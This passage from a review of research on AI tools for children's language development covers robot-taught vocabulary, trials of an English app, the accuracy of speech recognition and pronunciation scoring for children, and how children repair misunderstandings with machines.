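An LLM wrote stories of about 200 words on themes the child liked, such as ponies or *Minecraft*. Each story taught one word, used it at least three times and explained it in passing. The researchers' instructions to the model include a sample story about a dinosaur playing hide-and-seek, which explains that "gigantic means really, really big!" An early version taught three words per story, but children struggled to follow one that introduced "moon", "crater" and "gravity" together.

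After each story, the robot asked whether the child had liked it, then used the target word in a question about an event in the story, and then asked the child to connect the word to something new. The model wrote follow-up questions to the last two as the conversation went on. For example, if a child couldn't say how big an enormous treasure chest was, the robot might ask whether it was bigger or smaller than a basketball. If the child's answer showed understanding of the word, the model was supposed to ask for more.

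Antony and colleagues counted 682 follow-ups, of which only 200 were of this second kind. In most of the others, the robot simplified the question by offering two choices. This suggests that children often hadn't shown they understood, although the robot also misheard some correct answers.

The children used ELLA on an average of 5.9 of the eight days and heard an average of 13.9 stories, each with about seven uses of the target word. If the stories were spread evenly over the four words, the average child heard each word about 25 times, with a range from about seven times for George, who heard four stories, to more than 50 for Susan, who heard 30.

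At the end, the children recognised an average of 2.8 of their four words, 2.6 more than before. With only ten children, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1.7 to 3.5 words. The average child spent 1.4 hours with the robot, or about half an hour per word gained.

### How much of ELLA's gain could be guesswork?

The children gained an average of 2.6 words and finished with 2.8, so they must have started with an average of 0.2 out of four, or two correct answers out of 40 for the whole group. This is surprisingly few. Antony and colleagues modelled their test on the Peabody test, which shows four pictures for each word. If theirs did too, ten children guessing every time should have got about ten answers right. The chance of their getting two or fewer is about one in a thousand.

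The children were therefore probably not guessing at random in the first test. They may have said "I don't know" or been drawn to a wrong picture. The researchers may also have set aside words that a child already knew. An AI model made the test items for each child's words, so the items had not been through years of trials, as those in a standardised test have. A child could have got a known word wrong because the picture was badly drawn.

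The low starting score matters because guessing could inflate the gain if children guessed only in the second test. The formula from the preschool study, applied to four words, gives an estimate of how much:

2.8 = *k* + (4 − *k*) ÷ 4, so *k* = 2.4

On average, then, the children knew about 2.4 words and guessed another 0.4 correctly. If they already knew the 0.2 words they got right in the first test, they learned about 2.2 words, and guessing explains about 15% of the reported gain. If they had learned nothing and guessed every answer in the second test, they would have averaged about one word, a gain of only 0.8.

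The estimate depends on how plausible the wrong pictures were. A child who has heard several stories about a clumsy bear may not know what "clumsy" means but still rule out two pictures in which nothing goes wrong. She then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

| Pictures the child can't rule out | Words known after eight days | Words correct by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
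| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

In the least favourable of these cases, luck accounts for nearly half of the gain, but the children still know 1.6 words. Guessing therefore makes the result less precise, but it doesn't explain the whole gain.

### What else could have taught the words

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Few four-year-olds would pick up "gumption" by chance in eight days, so ordinary development probably explains little of the gain. Parents are a more likely cause, since they chose the words, attended many of the sessions, and kept a daily diary of whether anyone had heard the child use them.

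One evening, Sarah's parent was reading to her about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike, and asked Sarah what that was called. "Perseverance...and gumption!" Sarah replied. Her answer is an encouraging sign that she could use the words away from the robot, but her parent had given her a chance to practise them. Seven of the ten children already had daily reading time at home, so children in other families might get less of this help.

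The results would be easier to interpret if parents chose eight words and the researchers randomly picked four for the robot to teach. If parents didn't know which four, the difference in how well children learned the two sets would show what the robot contributed. Kory Westlund and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested children on words from both versions of their story.

The children also said 28 of the 40 words aloud at least once during sessions, for a total of 173 uses. But Grace and Susan said 109 of these, and repeating a word that the robot has just said takes less knowledge than thinking of it unprompted. In one session, Susan's older sibling whispered the answers to her.

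Children's turns also grew longer, by an average of 0.92 words between the first and second halves of the deployment. The children may have been becoming more fluent or more comfortable with the robot, but they may also have been following instructions. The manual that Antony and colleagues gave the families asked parents to remind children to speak in complete sentences so that the robot would understand them. Its examples include "yes, i want to hear another story", a seven-word answer where "yes" would be enough. Several parents said that their children made a deliberate effort to speak this way.

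The statistical evidence for longer turns is also weak. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of .037, but a test for a change in either direction would give about .07. The most likely explanation is that the children learned how to talk to this particular robot, which may be useful practice but isn't the same as learning new grammar.

### An English app compared with Candy Crush

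*The role of embedded Artificial Intelligence learning applications* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, describes a trial with 85 children aged five to seven at an urban and a rural primary school in Nanyang, central China. Each child drew a coloured ball to decide which app to use for 12 weeks. Forty-three used Zebra AI, a commercial app that teaches English, and a comparison group of 42 played the puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga*.

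Children in the Zebra AI group had five lessons a week, each about 15 minutes long, with animations, stories, speaking practice and quizzes. The app scored their pronunciation and chose review exercises based on their mistakes. These children didn't use the app's chatbot, which is only for more advanced learners, so the trial tested an adaptive language course rather than conversation with an LLM.

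Wang tested the children's English with the fifth edition of the Peabody test, which covers general vocabulary instead of a list of words from the app.

| Outcome | Zebra AI, before → after | Candy Crush, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English words understood (Peabody score) | 21.8 → 36.1 | 22.6 → 28.4 |
| Working memory | 6.9 → 8.1 | 7.3 → 7.4 |
| Theory of mind (understanding what others think and feel) | 4.0 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 4.6 |

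The Zebra AI group gained 14.3 points in vocabulary, compared with 5.9 for the Candy Crush group. After Wang adjusted for age and starting scores, the Zebra AI group finished 9.1 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 10.8. That is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, a large difference for a 12-week programme.

The Candy Crush group's progress shows why a study like ELLA's needs a comparison group. The puzzle game taught no English, so these children must have improved for other reasons, such as lessons at school, getting older or having taken the test before. Without this group, Wang might have credited the app with the full 14.3-point gain, even though the Candy Crush players gained about 40% as much without it.

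Guessing can't easily explain the difference, because both groups took the same four-picture test under the same rules. However, when a child seemed confused by an item, Wang explained it briefly in Mandarin. Wang tried to avoid giving hints, but a tester who didn't know which app each child had used would have been a better safeguard.

The comparison with Candy Crush was also a weak test. It shows that 12 weeks of on-screen English lessons teach more English than 12 weeks of a puzzle game, but, as Wang acknowledges, it can't separate the effect of the AI features from that of the lessons. That would take a third group with the same videos and quizzes but without the pronunciation scoring or personalised review. A fourth group could spend the same 15 minutes with an English teacher.

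The working memory result is harder to interpret. Children had a minute to memorise which animal lived in which coloured house, and only the Zebra AI group improved. Matching new words to pictures every day could plausibly train this skill, but the Zebra AI group started with slightly lower scores, and Wang treated the measure as exploratory. Children whose working memory improved more also tended to gain more vocabulary, but the link was not quite statistically significant. Theory of mind improved by about the same amount in both groups, so the app had no apparent effect on it.

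Of the 43 children who used Zebra AI, 38 said they felt very happy while doing so. They were least enthusiastic about the pronunciation feedback, which 72% rated positively. Games were the most popular feature, followed by a simulated video call in which a recorded English speaker seems to ring the child.

Children who enjoyed the app more completed more of the tasks (a correlation of 0.75) and gained somewhat more vocabulary (0.34). Wang takes this as a sign that enjoyment kept them learning. But Wang asked about enjoyment after the 12 weeks, so children may have enjoyed the app more because they had done well.

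Wang also interviewed eight parents and other caregivers. They reported better vocabulary and motivation, and said the app was affordable and made supervising homework less stressful. Their worries included screen time and inappropriate content.

### Which words children learned and how long they remembered them

Picture tests work best for concrete words. A drawing of antlers is hard to misread, but a drawing of "permission" has to show a whole scene, such as a boy asking his mother for a biscuit, and a child might choose it for some other reason. Several of ELLA's words were abstract in this way, so its scores are weaker evidence of what the children understood than scores for words like "antlers" would be.

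What children say can be better evidence of word learning than pointing at a picture, which can't show whether a child can explain an abstract word or apply it to something new. Natalie's friend Max heard one of her stories about the word "advocate" during a visit. When his mother arrived, he explained, "When you advocate for someone, you sort of stick up for them." Another child, Jason, called himself "clumsy" when a toy he was building fell apart.

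Parents noticed that some words were harder to learn or keep using. They thought "justice" was too abstract for children of this age, and said that "sheriff" and "somersault" rarely came up at home. After the robot is gone, children are likely to get more practice with words their families can use in everyday conversation.

Only some of the studies tested whether children remembered the words later. In the L2TOR trial, children still knew English words some weeks later, and the robot still had no advantage over the tablet. Kory Westlund and colleagues asked some of their children to retell the frog story after four to six weeks. These retellings contained an average of 0.21 target words, compared with 0.45 straight after the story. This doesn't prove that the children had forgotten the words, because a child can know "crag" and still say "rock". Antony and colleagues tested children only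 at the end of the eight days, and Wang only at the end of the 12 weeks, so neither study shows how much children would remember a month later.

Wang's trial is the only one of these studies to show a gain on a standardised vocabulary test. But because the children were beginners, general vocabulary differed little from the words in the lessons. The easiest items on an English vocabulary test are everyday words, many of which also appear in a beginners' course. The Zebra AI group's final average was 36, well below item 53, where the test normally starts for six-year-olds.

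None of these studies shows that a machine increased children's general vocabulary in their first language. A five-year-old already knows thousands of words, and a standardised test samples only a small number of them, so learning four new words, or even 24, would probably not change the score. To change it noticeably, a robot would have to teach hundreds of words or make the child better at learning them from other people.

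## Pronunciation and speech recognition

The ELLA robot misheard some correct answers, and the toy Gabbo replied cheerfully to a child who had said "I'm sad". Mistakes like these interrupt a conversation, but they are a bigger obstacle to teaching pronunciation, because a machine can't correct a sound it hasn't picked up accurately.

### How well machines recognise children's speech

Researchers usually report a word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with what the child said, and count the words it replaced, left out or added. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) gives the formula:

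word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken × 100

The word error rate can exceed 100% because software sometimes adds words that nobody said. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz) describes a child who said "firetruck", which a model transcribed as "why do not you wear". One wrong word and four extra ones make five errors for a single spoken word, or 500%.

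The example comes from a competition to improve the recognition of children's English, which ended in April 2026. The organiser then retrained the winning models on more recordings and released them. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives their error rates on recordings that the models had not been trained on:

| Child's age | Words wrong | Speech sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 31% | 36% |
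| 5 to 7 | 11% | 32% |
| 8 to 11 | 10% | 21% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% |

For children aged three and four, the word model gets nearly one word in three wrong. In a seven-word sentence such as "Bunny wants to go in the boat", it would make about two errors on average. The model is much more accurate for children aged five and over, and for the oldest children it is about as accurate as good software is for adults.

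A toy that runs on general-purpose software may do far worse. Flasterstein and colleagues put the error rates of leading models at 40% to 80% for children, compared with under 10% for adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports lower rates, 11% to 18% for children and as low as 5% for adults. The ranges probably differ so much because they come from different recordings. A ten-year-old reading into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than a three-year-old talking from across the room.

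Comparing children with adults in the same recordings avoids part of this problem. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five in one collection. In another, recorded by families at home with head-mounted cameras, the rates were 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with the worst results for the youngest. Homes are hard for the software even when adults are speaking, and so are classrooms. The model that won the competition got about 19% of words wrong on the main test but 48% in noisy classroom recordings.

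Speech recognition also makes more errors on short utterances. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tested four older models on about 1,000 American schoolchildren reading aloud. The best of them, a small version of OpenAI's Whisper, had an error rate of 85% in kindergarten and 17.5% in fourth grade. More than half of the kindergarten errors were words the software had added. The rate then rose from 19% in fifth grade to 30% in sixth, because the sixth graders mostly read single words. With a whole sentence, the software can use the other words to work out an unclear one. Singh and colleagues found that the number of words and the child's age affected accuracy most, followed by background noise and pronunciation. A two-year-old who says "more cookie" is at a disadvantage on nearly all of these factors.

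The age gap also appears in Bambara, a language of Mali. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a Bambara reading tool. Training on suitable recordings cut its error rate for children under ten from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older children. The developers' trial in Bamako schools included only readers aged ten or older, so it didn't test the tool on the age group that had the highest error rate.

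### Accents, bilingual children and the causes of errors

The age figures average over accents and language backgrounds, and recognition is less accurate for some children than for their age group as a whole. Thomas and colleagues found in 2023 that speech recognition worked better for children who spoke only English than for bilingual children, and worst for bilingual children who were stronger in their home language. Software has improved since, so the gap they measured is probably out of date. But Flasterstein and colleagues still list speakers of non-standard American English and children with speech disorders among those whose speech current systems recognize poorly. A family might buy an English-speaking toy because their daughter hears little English at home, but the toy is most likely to misunderstand children like her.

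*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found that the speech of children with more severe autism symptoms was harder to transcribe, both in children up to age eight and in older children.

Part of the difficulty is physical. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips, works roughly like a tube that is closed at one end. Its lowest resonance is:

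resonance = speed of sound ÷ (4 × length of the tube)

If the vocal tract is modeled as a uniform tube closed at one end, a man's 17.5 cm tract has its lowest resonance at about 500 hertz and a young child's 12 cm tract at about 730. Listeners tell vowels apart by such resonances, called formants, so software that has learned vowels from adults can mistake one of a child's vowels for another. The child's formants also keep changing as the child grows.

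Young children also pronounce words less consistently. A child may say "pasketti" for "spaghetti" at lunch and "sketti" at dinner. *BabAR* (2026) notes that the categories of speech sounds were designed for adults, so some toddler sounds don't fit any of them well. Software that transcribes individual speech sounds has an error rate below 10% for adults reading in quiet conditions. On everyday recordings of young children, two such systems had error rates above 120%. Training on children's speech lowered the rate by more than 80 percentage points.

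This suggests that the shortage of recordings is the most fixable cause. The competition gave its entrants about 515 hours of children's speech, a large collection for this field, but Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours, more than 1,300 times as much. The best entries cost an estimated $50 to $250 to train, so computing power was not the obstacle. Recordings of children, however, are hard to collect and share. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026), for example, used recordings of 147 children that the consent agreement doesn't allow the researchers to publish.

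### Whether children speak differently to machines

Children who expect a machine to misunderstand them may change how they talk to it. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 49 children aged 7 to 12 and 68 adults, all native English speakers from California. In a video call, each participant read sentences such as "The word is pig" to an experimenter and to an Amazon Echo, the smart speaker that runs Alexa. The experimenter and the Echo followed the same script, paused for the same length of time and responded to 4 of the 24 words as if they had misheard, with replies such as "I heard pick or pig". The Echo's replies and timing therefore gave participants no more reason to speak carefully than the experimenter's did.

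Both children and adults drew out their sentences more and spoke at a higher pitch to Alexa than to a person. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, especially after Alexa had apparently misheard them, while adults relied more on drawing out their sentences. Cohn and colleagues think that children have learned from experience to expect misunderstandings. Nearly all the children in the study had used a voice assistant before. Participants who thought of Alexa as somewhat like a person changed their speech in much the same way overall as the others.

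The changes were small. The statistical model's coefficients imply that children's sentences were at most about 8% longer with Alexa and about a quarter of a semitone higher in pitch. A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, so a parent overhearing the child would be unlikely to notice.

It's also unclear whether the changes made the words easier to understand. English speakers distinguish "pig" from "pick" partly by holding the vowel longer before the *g*, so a child who lengthened that vowel would be making a useful correction. Raising the pitch of the whole sentence doesn't help a listener choose between the two words. Cohn and colleagues measured only the length and pitch of whole sentences, so we can't tell from their results whether children were speaking more clearly or just putting in more effort. In the reading experiment by Xu and colleagues, children did pronounce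 their answers slightly more clearly to a smart speaker than to an adult, and parents reported a similar effort with ELLA.

Younger children may behave differently. Cohn and colleagues cite a German study in which five- and six-year-olds raised their pitch and loudness more for what seemed to be a person than for a voice assistant. This is the opposite pattern, but differences in the children's age, language or task could explain it.

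Children who speak carefully to Alexa may not carry that style over to people, even after years of daily use. People routinely adjust their speech to the listener and then switch back, and even three-year-olds use a special voice when they pretend to talk to a baby. Each child in the study by Cohn and colleagues took part in one session, so the experiment couldn't detect a lasting change.

Some parents worry that a child will pick up a device's accent. *Robot speech* (Hanulíková, Tolksdorf and Kapp, 2026) describes a study by Hong and Chen in which Mandarin-speaking children adjusted their pitch and vowels while talking with a virtual robot. Some adjusted much more than others, depending on their personality and how they saw the robot. People make similar adjustments when they talk to each other, usually without acquiring a new accent. To show that a device had changed children's accents,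 researchers would have to record the children talking to other people before and after months of use. They would also need a comparison group whose device had a different accent, because children's vowels can change for other reasons, such as starting school.

### Why a transcript can't correct pronunciation

Suppose a boy tells a toy "My wabbit is hungry". If the speech recogniser works well, it transcribes this as "My rabbit is hungry", and the language model replies by offering the rabbit a carrot. The conversation goes smoothly, but the transcript doesn't show that he said a *w*. If the recogniser works badly, it may produce "My habit is hungry", and the toy replies with something about habits. The boy can tell that something went wrong, but not which sound caused the problem or whether he made a mistake, because toys also mishear children who pronounce everything correctly.

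This is partly deliberate. The competition asked for models that write down the words a child meant to say, so "eye doh-noh" should become "I don't know". All the winners combined software that analyses the sound with a language model that helps predict the words. Flasterstein and colleagues conclude that context mattered about as much as the sound. But a system that gets better at guessing "rabbit" from context also becomes more likely to write "rabbit" when a child says "wabbit". Improvements that make a toy easier to talk to can therefore make it less able to notice mispronunciations.

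The error rates in the table fit this explanation. For children aged five to seven, the released models got 11% of words wrong but 32% of individual sounds, which suggests that the word model often finds the right word without clear evidence for every sound. Language models gave no clear advantage in the part of the competition on individual sounds.

A toy could still help without detecting the error. When it answers "Does your rabbit want a carrot?", the boy hears the correct sound straight after his attempt, much as in a recast. A parent who had noticed the error could also emphasise the *r* or choose a sentence with more *r*s, which the toy can't do.

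### Scoring each sound

Pronunciation software works differently. It usually knows in advance which word the child is trying to say, for instance because the screen shows a rabbit. It matches the recording to the sounds of that word and checks how well each one fits. A common score is called goodness of pronunciation (GOP), which Singh and colleagues define as follows:

GOP(*p*) = log [P(*p*) ÷ P(*q*)]

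Here *p* is the sound the child should have made, *q* is the sound that best fits the recording, and P is the probability that the software assigns to each. The software divides the sound into very short frames, estimates the probabilities in each frame, and averages their logarithms. If *p* fits best, it is the same as *q* and the score is 0. The worse *p* fits compared with *q*, the further the score falls below 0.

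Take the first sound of "wabbit", and imagine that it lasts only two frames. The software gives *r* a probability of 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second, and gives *w* 0.80 and 0.60. With natural logarithms:

log P(*r*) = (log 0.10 + log 0.20) ÷ 2 ≈ −1.96

log P(*w*) = (log 0.80 + log 0.60) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.37

GOP(*r*) = −1.96 − (−0.37) ≈ −1.59

In other words, *w* fits about five times as well as *r*. If the designers set the cut-off at −1, the app marks the *r* as wrong and can play the word again with that sound emphasised. At −2, the app would accept it. A stricter cut-off catches more mistakes but also rejects more correct sounds, and no setting avoids both missed mistakes and wrong rejections unless the probabilities are accurate.

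Shi and colleagues tested the accuracy of current systems by having 13 models write down the sounds in a recording and comparing the results with the sounds the word should contain. The children recorded were typically developing Spanish-English bilinguals aged three to seven, and most of the recordings were of them naming pictures. The researchers kept only those recordings in which two trained listeners independently heard exactly the same sounds, including at least one error. They also had adults deliberately mispronounce words. The table compares Microsoft's Azure pronunciation service, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Audio Flamingo 3, an open model that the researchers trained further for the task.

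| System | Speakers | Correct sounds it rejected | Errors it noticed | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Children | 29% | 86% | 42% |
| Gemini | Children | 24% | 80% | 52% |
| Audio Flamingo, retrained | Children | 21% | 91% | 56% |
| Azure | Adults | 6% | 91% | 71% |
| Gemini | Adults | 6% | 79% | 70% |
| Audio Flamingo, retrained | Adults | 3% | 96% | 86% |

In the last column, a rejection counts as right only if the child made a mistake and the system identified the sound the child used instead.

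The systems detected most of the children's errors, but they also rejected many correct sounds. If Azure's false rejections were independent, a child who said four sounds correctly would have at least one rejected about three times in four. The true rate for a fully correct word may be lower, because every recording in this test contained an error. But even half as many false rejections would discourage a four-year-old, who might also start changing sounds that were right.

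False alarms are a bigger problem in longer speech. In a passage of 100 sounds with one real mistake, a system that wrongly rejects 10% of correct sounds raises about ten false alarms and at most one true one. In a test with synthetic speech, Azure's rejections were right 71% of the time for single words but only 7% for passages, although it found about the same share of the mistakes in both. An app that has children practise one word at a time is therefore much more likely to give useful feedback than a toy that corrects a whole story.

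Limiting the task to one sound also helps. In *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 0.82 out of 1 at telling a correct American *r* from a distorted one. The best score for sorting speakers' pronunciation into three levels was 0.65, and half of those speakers were adults. The two tests used different recordings. A speech therapist working on *r* with a child mainly needs to know whether the child's *r* is correct or distorted.

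People don't always agree about pronunciation either. When trained listeners re-labelled 100 recordings of children aged 6 to 11 reading aloud, their agreement with the original labels was 66 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines missed errors and false alarms. The best model scored 55. Some apparent machine errors on such recordings may therefore come from real ambiguity. This explanation doesn't apply to the bilingual children's recordings in the table, because both listeners agreed on those.

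Some pairs of sounds, such as *f* and the *th* in "thumb", are hard to tell apart by ear. The models often confused the two, and many young children replace one with the other. A therapist can see whether the child's tongue is between the teeth, but a toy with only a microphone can't.

Even if an app could detect every difference in pronunciation, it would need to leave some uncorrected. Since *r* is one of the last sounds that children master, saying "wabbit" at four is usually normal. A Spanish accent isn't a speech error either. An app that marks every departure from one standard pronunciation would correct a bilingual child more often than her classmates, even if she was easy to understand.

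### Trials of practice with speech sounds

The largest trial here taught phonological awareness, the ability to hear and manipulate the parts of spoken words, rather than pronunciation. For example, a child might say what is left of *pingguo*, the Mandarin for "apple", without *ping*. Phonological awareness helps children learn to read. Zhang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading in children*, randomly assigned 165 Chinese kindergarteners with ADHD to three groups and analysed the 146 who finished. The children were about five and a half.

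All three groups used the chatbot Doubao for two half-hour sessions a week over eight weeks. One group practised syllables, rhymes, tones and first sounds. Another did the same exercises with clapping and chanting, for example two claps for the two syllables of *pingguo*. The third listened to stories. An assistant operated the device and brought the child's attention back to it, but wasn't allowed to explain or give hints.

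| Test (maximum score) | Sounds and rhythm, before → after | Sounds only, before → after | Stories, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables (16) | 8.4 → 12.4 | 7.5 → 10.7 | 8.2 → 8.9 |
| Rhymes (10) | 4.7 → 7.3 | 4.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 4.8 |
| Tones (10) | 4.9 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| First sounds (16) | 5.8 → 8.4 | 5.1 → 7.2 | 5.3 → 5.8 |
| Characters read (120) | 18.4 → 31.7 | 19.0 → 24.8 | 18.3 → 25.5 |

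Both groups that practised sounds improved more on the sound tests than the story group did. On the ten-question rhyme test, which gave three options per question, the rhythm group's score, corrected for guessing, rose from about two to about six, a large gain for eight hours of practice. Only the rhythm group learned to read more characters than the story group.

But the trial can't show that AI was a good teacher, because every group had the same AI. A person reading out the same exercises might have done as well or better. The tests closely resembled the exercises. The children took them straight after the programme, so it's unknown whether the gains lasted. Zhang and colleagues didn't record how accurately children answered during the sessions. It would have been useful to know how often the chatbot misjudged answers, since many were single syllables, the hardest kind of speech to recognise.

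The trial didn't measure pronunciation, an important limitation for parents who hope an app will make their child's speech clearer. A child can learn that *ma* without *m* leaves *a* and still mispronounce other sounds. Similarly, in Wang's trial, the Zebra AI app scored children's English pronunciation for 12 weeks, but Wang tested their vocabulary instead.

Estévez and colleagues (2021) studied robot-assisted speech therapy with five children over thirty weeks. A group this small can help therapists find out whether children will work with a robot for months, but it can't reliably show how much the robot adds to the therapy.

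Hanulíková and colleagues report that some studies of foreign-language lessons with robots found better pronunciation, while others found that only listening improved. They suspect that the tests differed too much to compare, and that synthetic voices vary too little in intonation. Learners form more robust categories of sounds when they hear different speakers, so adding voices to an app that always uses the same one may be an easy way to improve it.

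A useful trial for typically developing children would compare three groups: one using an app that scores each sound, one using the same app without the scores, and one practicing the same amount with an adult. Listeners who didn't know which group a child was in would judge recordings of the child talking to a person, at the end of the trial and again some months later. The recordings would include words the app hadn't taught. Without the comparison groups, a four-year-old's ordinary progress with sounds such as *r* and *th* could be mistaken for an effect of the app.

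## How children converse with machines, and whether the habits carry over

Besides learning to pronounce words clearly, children have to learn to hold a conversation. They have to answer the question they were asked, add something of their own, and notice and correct a listener's misunderstandings. Children learn this by talking with people, and some now also practise with machines.

### How an LLM's talk compares with a parent's

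In *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, Liu and Fourtassi (2024) used 40 conversations between caregivers and children aged two to five from CHILDES, a public archive of transcripts. They had two LLMs, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3, play the parent. In one test, the model replied to single remarks by the real children. In the other, two copies of the model talked to each other, one as the parent and one as the child.

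In the paper's sample dialogues, the real parent averaged 4.5 words per turn, with remarks such as "okay almost" and "you wanna hit it", while GPT-4o averaged 22. It answered one silence with 27 words, including an offer to hold a banana "and see if it feels fun to peel". When given three exchanges from a real conversation, it averaged 11 words. Each sample has only four adult turns, so these figures are just an illustration.

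Across all the conversations, adding three real exchanges to the prompt brought the models' sentence length and grammatical complexity much closer to those of real parents. But that prompt also told the model to keep its replies under 50 words, which may explain part of the change.

The examples did less to improve the conversation itself. In both tests, with and without examples, the two models stayed closer in meaning to what the child had just said than real parents did, and their own remarks varied less. In one sample, the simulated child says "My truck drive park!" and the simulated parent replies "Yes, your big red truck! We can drive it to the park!" This is a good recast, but the simulated parent mentions the "big red truck" in all four of its turns. The real parent, in the same number of turns, goes from suggesting a game of catch to showing the child how to hold his or her hands.

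Helpful recasts and mere repetition both score high on the measure of closeness, so it is unclear whether a child would learn less from the models' replies. Children benefit from hearing their own sentences in better form, but they also need a partner who introduces new words.

Imitating the form of parents' speech is easier than replying as they do. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) describes a small model trained only on caregivers' speech. Its sentences nearly matched the caregivers' in length and in the mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, but their vocabulary was less varied. The model wasn't just copying, since 60% of its four-word sentences appeared nowhere in the training data. But it generated isolated sentences, not replies to a child.

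How many questions an LLM asks depends partly on its instructions. Figueiredo simulated 1,200 exchanges between children and GPT-4o-mini, some of them with instructions based on how Brazilian parents help with homework. The model asked more questions with these instructions than without them, and the questions were deeper and more varied. This comparison doesn't show whether the model asked as many questions as a parent would.

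There is little evidence on the habits that matter most for learning. None of these studies measures how often an LLM expands or recasts what a real child says. Liu and Fourtassi measured how concrete the models' words were but not how difficult they were. They cite earlier work by Valentini and colleagues, who found that LLMs had trouble choosing simple words for young readers. All of these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do better.

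### What children do when the machine gets it wrong

Linguists use the term "repair" for a speaker fixing a misunderstanding, for example by repeating or rephrasing something. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) summarises the classic 1977 account by Schegloff and colleagues. They distinguished repairs by who points out the problem and who fixes it, and found that people generally prefer speakers to correct themselves. A grandmother who says "You saw a what?" gives the child a chance to make the correction.

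In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared how children repair breakdowns in conversation with a machine and with a person. They randomly assigned 71 children aged four to eight to make up two stories with either GPT-4, speaking through a smart speaker, or an experimenter who sat beside them. They then went through the videos and noted each breakdown and what the child did about it.

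| | With the AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 105 | 74 |
| Breakdowns the child tried to repair | 45 (43%) | 58 (78%) |
| – by repeating what she had said | 4 | 30 |
| – by correcting the partner | 8 | 14 |
| – by asking what the partner meant | 24 | 14 |
| – by going along with the mistake | 9 | 0 |

Children made no attempt to repair 60 of the 105 breakdowns in their conversations with the AI. In nine others, they went along with the AI's mistake. For example, one child said "Perhaps" and the AI heard "a hat". When it asked what colour the hat was, the child smiled awkwardly and answered "Yellow". Li and colleagues count this as a repair because it keeps the conversation going. Without these nine cases, children tried to repair only 34% of the breakdowns.

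The difference between partners is too large to attribute to chance, but its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for age, language skill and other differences between children, the odds of a repair were about 20 times as high with a person. The 95% interval is about 4 to 110, partly because only 44 of the children had any breakdowns.

The AI may also have given children fewer chances to repair. Most of the gap comes from repetition, and people usually repeat themselves because someone has asked them to. An experimenter who misses a word will probably say "Sorry?", but nothing prompts an AI storyteller to ask once its speech recogniser has returned "a hat". Li and colleagues don't report how often each partner signalled a problem.

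Children seem willing to repeat themselves when a machine asks. In *Getting acquainted*, a study of children meeting a robot, most repeated their answer more loudly if the robot asked its question again, even though they had just been taught how to talk to it. The storytelling toy in *Tinker Tales* (2026) responded to the fragment "scared and" by asking "Scared and.. what?", which invites the child to finish the sentence. Children also corrected this toy without being asked, as when one said "I didn't say soda" after it put a soda in the story.

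An experiment with staged errors avoids part of this problem, because the researchers decide when the partner misunderstands. Gampe and Zahner-Ritter's *Differences between human- and robot- directed speech and communication?* (2021) describes a treasure hunt in which 50 five-year-olds talked remotely to a partner called Sila. The researchers told half the children that Sila was a person and half that she was a voice assistant. They counted signs of grounding, such as "okay" or "what?", which show whether speakers have understood each other.

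In an early analysis of half the sample, children who thought they were talking to an assistant gave fewer of these signals. They also tended to say less and speak more slowly when Sila misunderstood them. The full study, *How children speak with their voice assistant Sila* (Gampe, Zahner-Ritter and colleagues, 2023), found that children were less likely to keep up the conversation after a staged error by the assistant than after one by a person.

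### Missed practice or good sense?

Fewer repairs could matter because repairing a misunderstanding is good practice in speaking. If a girl says "He took it" and her father asks "Who did?", she has to work out what he doesn't know and find the words for it. If she says "perhaps" unclearly and he hears "a hat", she has a reason to say it again more carefully. If a machine mishears her in the same way and she answers "Yellow" to its question about the hat, she gets neither kind of practice. The machine also keeps talking about a hat, so she doesn't hear a better version of what she meant to say.

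But children may have good reasons to treat machines differently. Repeating a word is of little use if the speech recogniser is likely to get it wrong again, and a yellow hat does no harm in a made-up story. Adults make a similar distinction. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which a program wrote one partner's side of a conversation, and in some conditions a person spoke its words aloud. Participants started fewer repairs when they knew the words came from a program.

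Li and colleagues examined whether children's beliefs about minds could explain how they respond to a machine's mistakes. Children who were more inclined to think that animals, machines and natural things have minds attempted more repairs with both partners. The link was not significantly stronger with the AI (p = .39), although the abstract describes it as stronger. The results therefore don't show that children let a machine's mistakes pass because they think it has no mind.

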